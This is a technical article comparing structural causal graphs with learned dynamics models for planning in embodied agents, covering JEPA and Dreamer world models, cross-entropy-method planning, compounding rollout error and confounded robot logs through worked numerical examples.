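# Causal world models for planning in embodied agents: structural causal graphs compared with learned dynamics models

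## Dynamics models, interventions and causal graphs

A dynamics model, or world model, predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Embodied agents, meaning robots or simulated bodies that act on their surroundings, plan by trying out candidate actions in the model and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Some researchers build the model around a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and give every variable its own rule for responding to its causes. Others use a learned dynamics model, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows an action, with no explicit graph.

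Advocates of causality disagree about whether a planning agent needs an explicit causal graph or only a network that predicts well. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, argue that robots need causal understanding, yet they list "predictive models cannot be causal" among the misconceptions of the field. In their view, a predictor trained on data from active interventions can count as a causal model even without an underlying causal theory. Part of the difficulty is that "world model" can mean a predictor of what comes next, a representation that compresses observations into usable variables, or a causal model that specifies mechanisms, as Kori and Russo (2026) observe in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*.

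### A hand, two blocks and a clock

The state s consists of the quantities that describe the environment at one moment, and the action a is what the agent does. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the state at the next time step is s′, given s and a.

Picture a robot hand that pushes a block, which pushes a second block, in a room with a clock. The action sets the hand's speed H. The state consists of the first block's speed B, the second block's speed K and the clock reading C. At every step:

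B′ = 0.5H + noise

K′ = 0.6B + noise

C′ = C + 1

Each noise term is random, has mean zero and is independent of everything else. The physics is crude (a block has no momentum of its own, and the second block lags the first by one step), but the reader can check the arithmetic by hand.

These equations form a structural causal model (SCM), in which each variable has its own mechanism that computes it from its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form as xᵢ := fᵢ(εᵢ; parents of xᵢ), where εᵢ is the noise. The sign := marks an assignment, meaning that the right side determines the left, not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the causal graph, here H → B′, B → K′ and C → C′. All the arrows run forward in time, so the graph has no loops even when objects push each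 other back and forth.

### Setting, seeing and imagining

An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable from outside, replacing the mechanism that normally determines it and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an SCM of recorded data also contains a mechanism for the action, which is the data collector's rule for choosing it. An agent that acts for itself replaces that rule.

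If both blocks start at rest and we apply do(H = 2), the expected value of B one step later is 0.5 × 2 = 1, while K is still 0 on average because the first block has not yet moved when the step begins. One step after that, the expected value of K is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A multi-step prediction made by feeding a model its own outputs is called a rollout.

If the hand stays at 2 but do(B = 0) clamps the first block, B = 0 replaces the equation B′ = 0.5H + noise. The second block's equation is unchanged and gives 0.6 × 0 = 0, so K stays at 0 on average. This holds however hard the hand pushes, because the hand affects the second block only through the first. Turning the clock forward changes neither block.

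Observing a value is different from setting it. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with an espresso machine that has a pressure gauge. While the gauge works, its reading is good evidence about the boiler, so p(pressure | reading) centres on the reading. If someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure does not change, so p(pressure | do(reading)) equals p(pressure). Likewise, in a log of the blocks, a fast second block is evidence that the first block was moving a step earlier, but a robot that grabs the second block and drags it along does not affect the first.

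A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular past case had the action been different. Suppose the hand moved at speed 2 and the first block moved at 1.3, of which 0.3 came from a chance disturbance. Had the hand stayed still on that occasion, the block would have moved at 0.3, whereas its expected speed under do(H = 0) is 0.

Bareinboim and colleagues call these three activities seeing, doing and imagining, and arrange them in layers. Data from a lower layer generally don't settle questions in a higher one. A quantity is identifiable when the available kind of data, under stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Kori and Russo explain the intuition as a test of whether two candidate models can fit the same evidence and still give different values for the quantity. In the taxonomy in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues,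 2021), a purely statistical model predicts well only while conditions stay the same, a causal graph with its probabilities also covers interventions, and an SCM covers counterfactuals as well. The taxonomy also lists whether each kind of model can be learned from data, with an unqualified yes only for the statistical model.

### One transition, written two ways

The transition for the blocks can take a dense form:

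p(s′ | s, a) = p(B′, K′, C′ | B, K, C, H)

or a factored one:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(B′ | H) × p(K′ | B) × p(C′ | C)

In general, the factored form is the product over state variables j of p(s′ⱼ | parents of s′ⱼ). A graph-structured model predicts each next-step variable only from its parents, whereas a dense model lets it depend on all current variables and the action.

Because the noise terms are independent, a dense model can also be written as a product of separate predictions for B′, K′ and C′. The difference is that it uses all four inputs for each one. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lists this independence among its assumptions and warns that it may fail when the state is an image.

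If the graph is correct, the dense and factored forms describe the same distribution, since p(B′ | B, K, C, H) equals p(B′ | H). Their estimates can differ when data is limited. If each of the four inputs can take ten values, a dense table for B′ needs 10⁴ = 10,000 rows, while the factored table needs 10. A neural network does not fill in a table, but it still has to learn from examples that K and C are irrelevant to B′, and it may rely on K and C where the examples don't show this.

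Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot that faces two doors and a wall clock. A dense model's prediction for door A can be wrong when the clock shows a time that never occurred in training, or when door B stands at an unfamiliar angle. Such states are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. A graph-structured model with no arrows from the clock or door B to door A cannot make this mistake, because neither is an input to its prediction for door A.

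A planner can also use the graph to find variables it can ignore. Wang and colleagues sort variables into those the agent's actions can change, those it cannot change but that affect the results of its actions (such as an obstacle in front of a door), and the rest. In the example, B and K are controllable and the clock C belongs to the rest, so a planner can safely drop C unless the task depends on it, as with a reward for opening the door at one o'clock.

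### When a plain predictor gets action effects right

A planner chooses actions by its own criterion. The cross-entropy method (CEM), for example, samples action sequences, keeps the best and resamples around them. A planner therefore needs the model to estimate p(s′ | s, do(a)), the distribution of next states when the action is set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the transition probabilities in the Bellman equation, the recursive formula for a policy's long-run value, must be interventional. A network trained on logged data instead estimates p(s′ | s, a), the distribution of next states when the action is observed.

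The two agree when the data record the full state and nothing hidden drives both the action and the outcome. To see why, let u stand for whatever matters to the outcome but is missing from the record s. Then

p(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ p(s′ | s, a, u) × p(u | s, a)

p(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ p(s′ | s, a, u) × p(u | s)

The two lines differ only in the last factor. Observing an action may provide information about u, because whoever chose the action may have known u, but setting the action provides none. If s contains the full state, there is no u left and the two lines are equal.

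They also coincide under a weaker condition. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves the equality for robot manipulation when s is the complete recorded history and the objects' physical properties u are unseen. The proof requires the logged actions to depend only on that history and independent randomness, so that p(u | s, a) = p(u | s). A robot that cannot see a block's mass can still learn the correct average effects of pushing it, provided that whoever chose the pushes could not see the mass either. The equality fails when a confounder, an unrecorded cause, influences both the action and its outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an inventory problem in which a transition has probability 0.1 when the action is only observed and 0.82 when the same action is imposed from outside.

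Data that an agent gathers itself meet the condition because the agent can only act on what it has recorded. According to *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), ordinary likelihood training then gives an unbiased estimate of the transition model, and the same holds for data logged by someone else if the logging policy used no information that the learner lacks. Gupta and colleagues are right that a plain predictor can learn correct action effects under these conditions without anyone drawing a graph first.

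The log must also contain the actions in question, a requirement that statisticians call positivity. Suppose that no variables are hidden, but the log runs the hand at 2 whenever the clock reading is even and at 0 whenever it is odd. A network that ignores the hand and predicts B′ = 1 after every even reading and 0 after every odd one fits the log as well as the true rule does. If a planner then sets H = 2 at an odd reading, the network predicts 0, but the correct expectation is 1. The equality between seeing and doing is guaranteed only for the combinations of clock reading and hand speed in the log. Random hand speeds would fix this, as would a graph with no arrow from C to B′, which rules out the clock explanation before any data arrive.

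### What a graph adds

The main benefit researchers claim for a causal graph is modularity, meaning that an agent can learn mechanisms separately and reuse them in new combinations. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that an agent whose modules match physical mechanisms may need to adapt only a few of them in a new environment, and so should need fewer examples.

If sandpaper is placed under the second block, so that K′ = 0.3B + noise, the agent must relearn p(K′ | B) but can keep p(B′ | H), and the two-step prediction after do(H = 2) drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If instead the surface stays the same and a third block is placed behind the second, with the same rule of contact, the agent can apply the 0.6 rule again and expect 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the third block three steps after the push, even though it has never seen three blocks in a row. A dense network built for these four inputs has no input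 for the new block. Yang and colleagues design their model for this situation by using one set of learned functions for all pairs of objects, so an extra object requires more evaluations of the functions but no new parameters.

Reuse depends on choosing the right pieces, which goodness of fit alone cannot identify. Suppose the hand speeds in a log vary around zero with variance 4, and the first block's noise has variance 1. The data then support a rule that predicts B′ from H with slope 0.5 and a rule that predicts H from B′ with slope 1 equally well. If the robot now moves its hand more gently, with variance 1, the forward slope is still 0.5, but the backward slope falls to 0.4 although the physics has not changed. A dynamics model has an advantage because it predicts later values from earlier ones. A causal graph extends this stability to individual variables. According to *Identifiable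 Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), without a causal factorisation, a shift in the data means fine-tuning the whole learned model.

This argument assumes that changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms. Putting sandpaper under one block fits this assumption, but wetting the table changes the friction of every object at once, which fits it poorly unless the model represents friction as a separate variable.

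Someone must also supply the causal graph's variables. Gupta and colleagues point out that sensory input seldom comes as well-defined quantities that one could intervene on. A camera produces pixels, and a network that compresses them produces a latent state, a vector whose entries need not correspond to any object. Some networks divide this vector into slots, each meant to describe one object, but a slot is not guaranteed to describe exactly one.

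The graph may also be wrong. In simulations, where the true graph is known, researchers score a learned graph by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges in which the two differ. A graph that adds C → B′ and omits B → K′ is at distance 2, but the two errors have different effects. The extra arrow makes the model a little more like a dense one. The missing arrow prevents the model from using the first block to predict K′, and more data cannot correct this unless the graph is revised.

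### Another use of the word "causal"

Many recent papers use "causal" in a different sense. In work on sequence models, a causal network predicts each moment using only earlier moments. Engineers enforce this with a mask on attention, the operation by which a network weighs the parts of its input. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot model that predicts video and then decodes actions from the predicted frames. "Causal" in the title means that the model attends only to the past, which the paper justifies on the ground that the physical present depends only on the past. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) also describes pre-training a "causal world model" for video, and "causal" again refers to the attention mask.

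The mask matters for control because a robot cannot use future frames, but it does not establish which earlier variable caused what. In the log where hand speed and clock reading always changed together, a perfectly masked network could still predict the first block from the clock. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) blurs the difference between hiding future frames and identifying causes when it presents masked architectures as a way to "internalize underlying causal laws".

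*Vid2World* (2025), which converts video generators into interactive world models, distinguishes temporal causality, meaning dependence on the past alone, from interventional causality, which concerns p(s′ | s, do(a)). The paper claims that its method also implicitly achieves interventional causality because it amplifies the influence of the action signal on the generated video. The derivation does not support this claim, because it contains only conditional probabilities learned from the training data, and amplifying a conditional probability does not make it interventional. If a confounder shaped the logged actions, stronger guidance strengthens the confounded association along with the real effect.

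## How learned dynamics models predict and plan

An agent with a learned dynamics model must choose actions from camera images without anyone first naming variables such as the hand, the blocks or the clock. In most current systems, an encoder network compresses the image into a latent state z, and a predictor network takes z and a candidate action a and outputs ẑ, an estimate of the next latent state. The agent then either uses the predictor to search through candidate actions or follows a policy, a network trained on the predictor's rollouts to map states directly to actions. Designs differ mainly in which information the training loss forces the latent state to retain.

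### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the embedding of the next image, which is the vector the encoder assigns to it, without reconstructing the image. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) states the hypothesis behind this design, that the future is easier to predict in a learned representation than in raw observations. For example, a robot pushing a cup doesn't need to predict the exact reflections on the table.

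Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a small and complete example. Their encoder turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 192 numbers, and their predictor estimates the next 192 numbers from the recent ones and the action. Together the networks have 15 million parameters. One graphics processor (GPU) trains them in a few hours on recorded images and actions, with no rewards. The loss is

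L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next latent states. The model could reduce this term to zero by encoding every image as the same vector, which makes the next vector trivial to predict but the encoding useless. This problem is called collapse. The second term, with weight λ = 0.1, penalises collapse by pushing the latent vectors of a training batch, Z, towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. SIGReg measures the fit by projecting the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and testing how close each projection is to a Gaussian.

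*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, avoids collapse by training the encoder first and freezing its weights before training the predictor. The encoder learns from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. The predictor, which has about 300 million parameters, then learns the effects of actions entirely from roughly 62 hours of footage of a robot arm under human remote control.

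### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

PlaNet (2019) planned at every step. Its successors, the Dreamer systems, starting with Dreamer (2020), instead train a policy on rollouts "imagined" by the model, so they need no search when the agent acts. The third version handled many kinds of task with one set of hyperparameters. The imagined rollouts predict what actions would lead to from some starting point, which is an interventional question, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues use "imagining" to mean counterfactual reasoning.

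Earlier Dreamer models keep a recurrent latent state, a memory that the network updates with each new image and action, because a single image does not show how fast a block is moving or what stands behind a door. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), replaces the recurrent network with a transformer that attends to past frames directly. Its training has three phases.

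In the first phase, an autoencoder learns to compress video frames into latent vectors from which it can redraw them, so that, unlike in a JEPA, the latent state must retain the look of the scene. A dynamics model then learns to remove noise from these vectors. Training mixes a clean latent z with random noise n, giving z̃ = (1 − τ)n + τz for some τ between 0 and 1, and the network f tries to recover z from the mixture, the earlier frames and the actions:

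L = (0.9τ + 0.1) × ‖f(z̃, τ, a) − z‖²

The weight in front counts heavily corrupted examples less, because the best guess for them is little more than the average of the dataset. To predict a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. (A companion loss term teaches it to take such large steps.)

In the second phase, the network also learns to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards. In the third phase, the dynamics model stays fixed while reinforcement learning on generated rollouts improves the policy. This training makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely if they turn out worse, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour it learned by imitation.

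Dreamer 4 includes what amounts to a causal restriction set by hand. Its transformer receives a description of the task, but an attention mask stops that description from reaching the part that predicts frames, so the task can affect the predicted future only through the actions. In a causal graph, there would be no arrow from the task to the next state. Hafner and colleagues use the mask to prevent what they call causal confusion.

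Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 on obtaining diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions chosen from raw pixels. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do this from recorded data alone. It learned from about 2,500 hours of human play, according to a later revision of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and Hafner and colleagues say this is a hundredth of the data used by an earlier offline agent from OpenAI. The result is strong evidence that the model is accurate, because the policy never played the real game during training and nothing outside the model could correct the model's mistakes.

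### Video generators as simulators

Other developers build models that predict the future as video a person could watch. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey, lists OpenAI's Sora, DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos among the systems that brought this approach to prominence, and notes that Sora set off a debate about whether a video generator is a world model at all. An embodied agent needs video that responds correctly to its actions. A generator that meets this condition can be used to train policies, test them, or make predictions inside a planner.

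Dreamer 4 closely resembles these systems, since its dynamics model is also a video diffusion model that takes actions as input. But Hafner and colleagues argue that controllable generators such as Genie 3 still have difficulty simulating the precise physics of object interactions, and that many of them need several GPUs to simulate one scene in real time.

### Choosing actions with the cross-entropy method

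JEPA models usually come without a policy, so the agent has to search for actions. LeWorldModel does this with the cross-entropy method (CEM). In its PushT task, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The goal is an image of the finished arrangement, which the encoder turns into a goal vector z_g.

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sequence has five blocks of five actions, which covers 25 time steps.
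2. Draw 300 sequences from the distribution.
3. For each sequence, encode the current image and roll the predictor out for five steps, one per block of actions.
4. Score each sequence by ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the final predicted latent state and the goal.
5. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest scores, and set the mean and variance of the distribution to theirs.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, up to 30 times on PushT and 10 times on the other tasks.
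7. Carry out the resulting plan, take a new image and start again.

One plan on PushT can thus take 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 calls to the predictor. Maes and colleagues report planning in under one second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which predicts a whole grid of image features for every frame. CEM doesn't guarantee the best plan, and it becomes harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

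The score in step 4 is the only part of the procedure that depends on the task. Using it assumes that a smaller distance in latent space means progress in the world. When the planner looks only one step ahead, this assumption fails whenever the agent must first move away from the goal, for example to get around an obstacle.

*V-JEPA 2* uses the same method with 800 samples, 10 rounds and a horizon of a single action, which takes 16 seconds per action on one GPU. The paper also tested Cosmos, fine-tuned on the same robot data, as the predictor in the same planner. With 80 samples, Cosmos needed four minutes per action. In one laboratory, it reached target positions in 80% of trials, against 100% for V-JEPA 2, and never picked up and placed a cup, which V-JEPA 2 did in 80% of trials. Both grasped a box in 20% of trials. Each figure rests on ten trials, and Cosmos had a tenth of the samples,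 so the comparison is better evidence of how slow it is to generate video inside a search loop than of which model represents the scene better.

### How errors compound over a rollout

The blocks from the previous section show the simplest way for errors to grow. Suppose a learned model overestimates both contact rules by 10%, using 0.55 for 0.5 and 0.66 for 0.6. With the hand at speed 2, it predicts a speed of 1.1 instead of 1 for the first block and 0.726 instead of 0.6 for the second, an error of 21%. After ten contacts with the same 10% error, the predicted speed would be about 2.6 times the true one. Errors do not always grow. If the model adds 0.1 to the first block's speed but has the second rule right, the second block's speed is off by only 0.06, because the contact passes on 0.6 of the error. In grasping, though, even a small error in the gripper's position can determine whether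 the robot touches the cup at all.

A second source of error is that, in a rollout, the predictor receives its own previous output, which may be unlike anything in the training data. During ordinary training, known as teacher forcing, it always receives the latent state of a real image. Planning adds to the problem because CEM ranks sequences by predicted score alone, so a sequence that the model wrongly expects to reach the goal can beat one that really would.

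Designers limit prediction error in several ways. Replanning from a fresh image, as in step 7, discards the accumulated error. Dreamer 4 slightly corrupts the past frames it feeds to its dynamics model, so that small flaws in generated frames have less effect on later predictions. *V-JEPA 2* adds a training loss on two-step predictions, in which the predictor uses its first output as input for the second step.

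The length of these training rollouts appears to affect planning. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained JEPA predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and tested them on a simulated task where a kitchen appliance blocks the straight path to the target. After training with two-step rollouts, model size hardly predicted success, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The team then repeated only the final stage of training, with ten-step rollouts and higher-resolution images. With these changes, performance rose steadily with training compute, although models below 300 million parameters still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Because the team changed rollout length and image resolution together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

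LeWorldModel also succeeds less often on PushT at longer planning horizons. In tests by Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, 2026), it succeeded in 98% of trials at the planning horizon used in training and in 53% at twice that horizon.

### Accurate predictions and poor plans

Many researchers choose between versions of a model by prediction error, usually one step ahead, on the assumption that a model with lower error will plan better. Cheung and He (2026) tested this assumption on LeWorldModel in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They trained a small decoder to read positions and angles from the latent states of real images, then froze it and applied it to predicted latent states to measure errors in physical units. They then took the released models for three simulated tasks, trained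 them for five more epochs (passes through the data) with three random seeds, and ran the same CEM planner on the same 50 test problems before and after this training.

On PushT, the first extra epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the error by a further 11%, but success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 saved models from the first epoch onwards, error and success were uncorrelated (correlation −0.010). In TwoRoom, where the agent has to find a doorway between two rooms, the error fell by 93% and success fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is well within the noise.

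A success rate of 94% leaves little room to improve, so Cheung and He looked separately at problems where the block starts in a region that the training data seldom covers. Success there rose from 80.0% to 89.2% after one epoch and finished at 87.5%, so the later gains in prediction did not raise it further, although there was room to improve. Noise is a more serious limit. They estimate that 50 test problems are too few to detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points, and the unmodified model for a third task, moving a cube with a robot arm, scored anywhere from 58% to 84% depending on the planner's random seed. The study shows that one-step error is a poor way to choose among good versions of one small model. It does not show that accuracy is unimportant, since the first and largest improvement in prediction helped.

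*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, reports a similar result. Of three trained versions tested on TwoRoom, the one with the lowest one-step error planned worst. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, and three models are too few to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of one-step error.

Zholus and colleagues conclude more optimistically that prediction error is a reliable substitute for tests on a robot. However, they measured error over nine-step rollouts and compared models whose sizes span a factor of several hundred. Both findings can be true, because error over a long rollout can separate weak models from strong ones even if one-step error cannot rank models of similar quality. In a task that required pushing an object to a target, no model succeeded until training had used about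 10²² arithmetic operations, so improvements in prediction below that threshold did not lead to any success.

Part of the explanation is that an average error treats all mistakes alike. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) held a model's total error fixed and varied which parts of the state it fell on. Models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded in 97% and 37% of planning tasks. Total error correlated weakly with success (rank correlation −0.25), while error on the variables that affect the decision correlated strongly (−0.84). The ranking of models could reverse from one task to another, just as an error about the clock in the blocks example matters only when the task depends on the time.

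Kim (2026) states formally in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state can carry enough information to predict future observations and still lose distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action. To avoid this, some models don't predict observations. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns to predict only quantities that matter for planning.

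Strohm and colleagues built SLIM, a simulated benchmark in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. The LeWorldModel recipe, which solved 98% of PushT problems, solved 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. Under random actions, only 0.37% of the image changes per prediction step on SLIM, against 0.64% on PushT. An encoder can therefore ignore the disc and the objects with almost no increase in prediction loss, and training produced such an encoder. Neither the disc nor the objects could be located from the latent state, and the predicted future barely depended on the action. Every plan received nearly the same score, so CEM had almost no basis for choosing between them.

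The team repaired the model by adding one loss, which trains a small network to infer the action from two consecutive latent states, so the encoder must keep whatever the action changed. Overall success rose to 35%. When the team shuffled the actions among the training examples and left everything else in place, success stayed near zero, so the gain came from the information about actions. The repaired model learned the effect of the actions from the same recordings, so the data already contained it, but the original loss did not require the encoder to represent it. This matters for the dispute over causal models because a network trained to predict may not learn an effect even when the data are sufficient to identify it.

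The repaired model's 35% success rate is an average over problems of very different difficulty. The model solved 99% of the problems that only required moving the disc, 24% of the easier pushes, 16% of the harder ones and none of the hardest. A policy that ignored the goal and always moved in one well-chosen direction already solved 20% of the easier pushes. When the planner received images of intermediate stages instead of the final image alone, success rose from 27% to 62% on the easier pushes and from 16% to 55% on the harder ones, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in planning far ahead.

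### The strongest results so far

In simulation, learned models plan well over short distances. LeWorldModel scored between 84% and 96% on PushT across the planning seeds of Cheung and He. Its standard tests on TwoRoom and the cube task place the goal only 25 time steps ahead of the start, and the TwoRoom reproduction found that changing only the distance to the goal could move the success rate between 14% and 80%. LeWorldModel beat PLDM, an earlier JEPA trained from pixels, on PushT but lost to it on TwoRoom, the simplest of the four tasks. For long tasks, the best evidence remains Dreamer 4's success in obtaining diamonds in Minecraft, where a learned policy chose the actions instead of a planner.

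Without further training, *V-JEPA 2* controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from its training data. Averaged over both laboratories, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, but for this task it received two intermediate goal images as well as the final one.

RoboJEPA removes that help and plans towards a single image of the finished task. It was trained on 23 public datasets with 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions. The table compares its two largest models with π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, which are vision-language-action models. They map images and a written instruction to motor commands without planning through a dynamics model.

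| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | one image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | one image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π₀.₅ | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π₀-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these results, because the systems receive their goals in different forms and the vision-language-action models were fine-tuned on a dataset dominated by pick-and-place, in which instructions to "lift" are rare. The trend is clearer within the RoboJEPA family, where success improves with model size on all three tasks. In the object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

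Making these models larger may not improve them much further. The error curves that Zholus and colleagues fitted to their models suggest that the largest can learn little more from their current data. The researchers expect further progress to require more, and more varied, recordings of robots acting.

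## When logged actions give the wrong effect

Robot logs usually come from human operators or an older policy, and either may have acted on something the log leaves out. For example, an operator can see that the floor is wet, but the log records only the push and its result. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem when a robot with extra sensors gathers data for a robot without them. Because the missing variable is a confounder, a dynamics model can fit the log perfectly and still predict the wrong result for the agent's own actions.

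### The slippery floor

A robot has to move a box across floors that are slippery or sticky with equal chance. The log does not record which. The operators can tell, and they push gently on 90% of slippery floors and hard on 90% of sticky ones. On a slippery floor, the box moves with probability 0.9 after a gentle push and 1.0 after a hard one. On a sticky floor, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. A typical thousand pushes looks like this:

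| Floor | Gentle pushes | Box moved | Hard pushes | Box moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 450 | 405 | 50 | 50 |
| Sticky | 50 | 5 | 450 | 225 |
| Both (all the log shows) | 500 | 410 | 500 | 275 |

From the bottom row, a model learns that gentle pushes work with probability 410/500 = 0.82 and hard pushes with probability 275/500 = 0.55, so a planner that uses it will push gently. Yet the hard push is better on both floors. If the robot sets the strength itself, without regard to the floor, the probabilities are:

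p(moves | do(gentle)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

p(moves | do(hard)) = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The ranking reverses because a gentle push in the log is evidence of a slippery floor, where almost any push works, but the planner's choice of a gentle push is not evidence about the floor. As a result, the planner moves the box half the time when it could have moved it three times in four.

### Why neither more data nor a graph is enough

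Increasing the number of gentle pushes from 500 to 50,000 reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 0.017 to about 0.0017, but the estimate is still centered on the wrong value, 0.82.

A different world would also produce the same log of pushes and results. Suppose the floor made no difference, gentle pushes worked 82% of the time, hard pushes worked 55% of the time, and the operators chose between them by tossing a coin. The bottom row of the table would look the same, but the gentle push really would be better. The effect of pushing is therefore not identifiable from pushes and results alone, however large the log or the network.

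The log narrows the possibilities a little. Gentle pushes that worked make up 41% of all pushes. If every push had been gentle, the success rate would have been at least 0.41 (if all the pushes that were actually hard had failed) and at most 0.91 (if they had all worked). For hard pushes, the range is 0.275 to 0.775. The two ranges overlap, so the log doesn't show which push is better.

**Drawing a causal graph does not remove the confounder.** The correct graph here has arrows from floor to push, from floor to box and from push to box. It therefore has a second route between push and box, running backwards through the floor, which statisticians call a backdoor path. The graph shows where adjustment is needed, but not which of the logged floors were slippery. A graph-structured model whose only arrow runs from push to box will learn 0.82 and 0.55, just as a dense model does. Yang and colleagues'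 robot model builds a new graph for every candidate action, but they still plan to probe where their method breaks down by testing it with a logging policy that has privileged information.

### What recovers the true effect

Randomising the action removes the arrow from floor to push. If a coin decides the strength, half the gentle pushes land on each kind of floor, and the log shows 0.5 and 0.75 directly. The price is a lot of bad pushes: in a thousand trials, about 250 would be gentle pushes on sticky floors, and about 25 of those would work. (In a simulator, one can also rerun the same situation with each action.)

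The alternative is to record the floor and adjust for it. Backdoor adjustment estimates the effect separately for each value of the recorded variable z and then averages, using how common each value is overall:

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_z p(y | a, z) × p(z)

For gentle pushes, the table gives 405/450 = 0.9 on slippery floors and 5/50 = 0.1 on sticky ones. Each floor makes up half the log, so the two rates get equal weight and average to 0.5. The same steps give 0.75 for hard pushes. The raw figure of 0.82 for gentle pushes instead weights the floors by 0.9 and 0.1, their shares among gentle pushes. The formula also needs positivity, meaning that the log must include both kinds of push on both floors. Without gentle pushes on sticky floors, the 0.1 could not be calculated.

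The variable z needs to capture whatever influenced the choice of push and is also related to what happens to the box, so it doesn't have to be the floor itself. Suppose the operators could not see the floor and relied on a wetness sensor that is wrong one time in five. Adjusting for the sensor reading would still give exactly the right effect, because the floor could influence the push only through the reading.

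If the operators instead saw the floor itself and the log contains only that same sensor's reading, adjustment gives 0.77 for gentle and 0.58 for hard, which is still the wrong order. With a sensor that is right 95% of the time, adjustment gives 0.63 and 0.67, which is the right order, but the difference is much too small. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adjusting for a noisy proxy for the hidden cause improved policies in small simulated decision problems, and that the advantage grew with the strength of the confounding. As the floor example shows, though, a policy can improve while the estimates behind it are still biased.

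It is also unsafe to adjust for everything in the log. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where a hidden wind disturbs the robot's compass. Methods that used the compass learned to turn into walls when the wind changed direction. Methods that followed the causal graph left out the compass, which a rule of using every sensor would have included, and navigated by position, joint angles and velocities.

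Some confounders are hidden even from the operator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates causes that only the expert can see from noise that affects both the action and the outcome without the expert's knowledge. Logging everything the operator saw would not capture this noise, such as a tremor that shakes the operator's hand and the box together.

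### Confounded by its own policy

Data that an agent gathers itself are normally free of confounding, but only if the model uses the whole record. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies partial models, which save computation by predicting only some of what the agent observes. Anything the policy saw that such a model skips becomes a confounder. For example, a partial model might predict the reward of a sequence of actions from the starting state alone, skipping everything the agent sees on the way.

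"Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal chance. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. Always hugging therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But if the logged agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, a model trained without information about which bear it met learns that "visit the forest, then hug" gives a reward of almost 1. If staying at home gives 0.6, a planner using this model chooses the forest, where the best policy averages 0.5.

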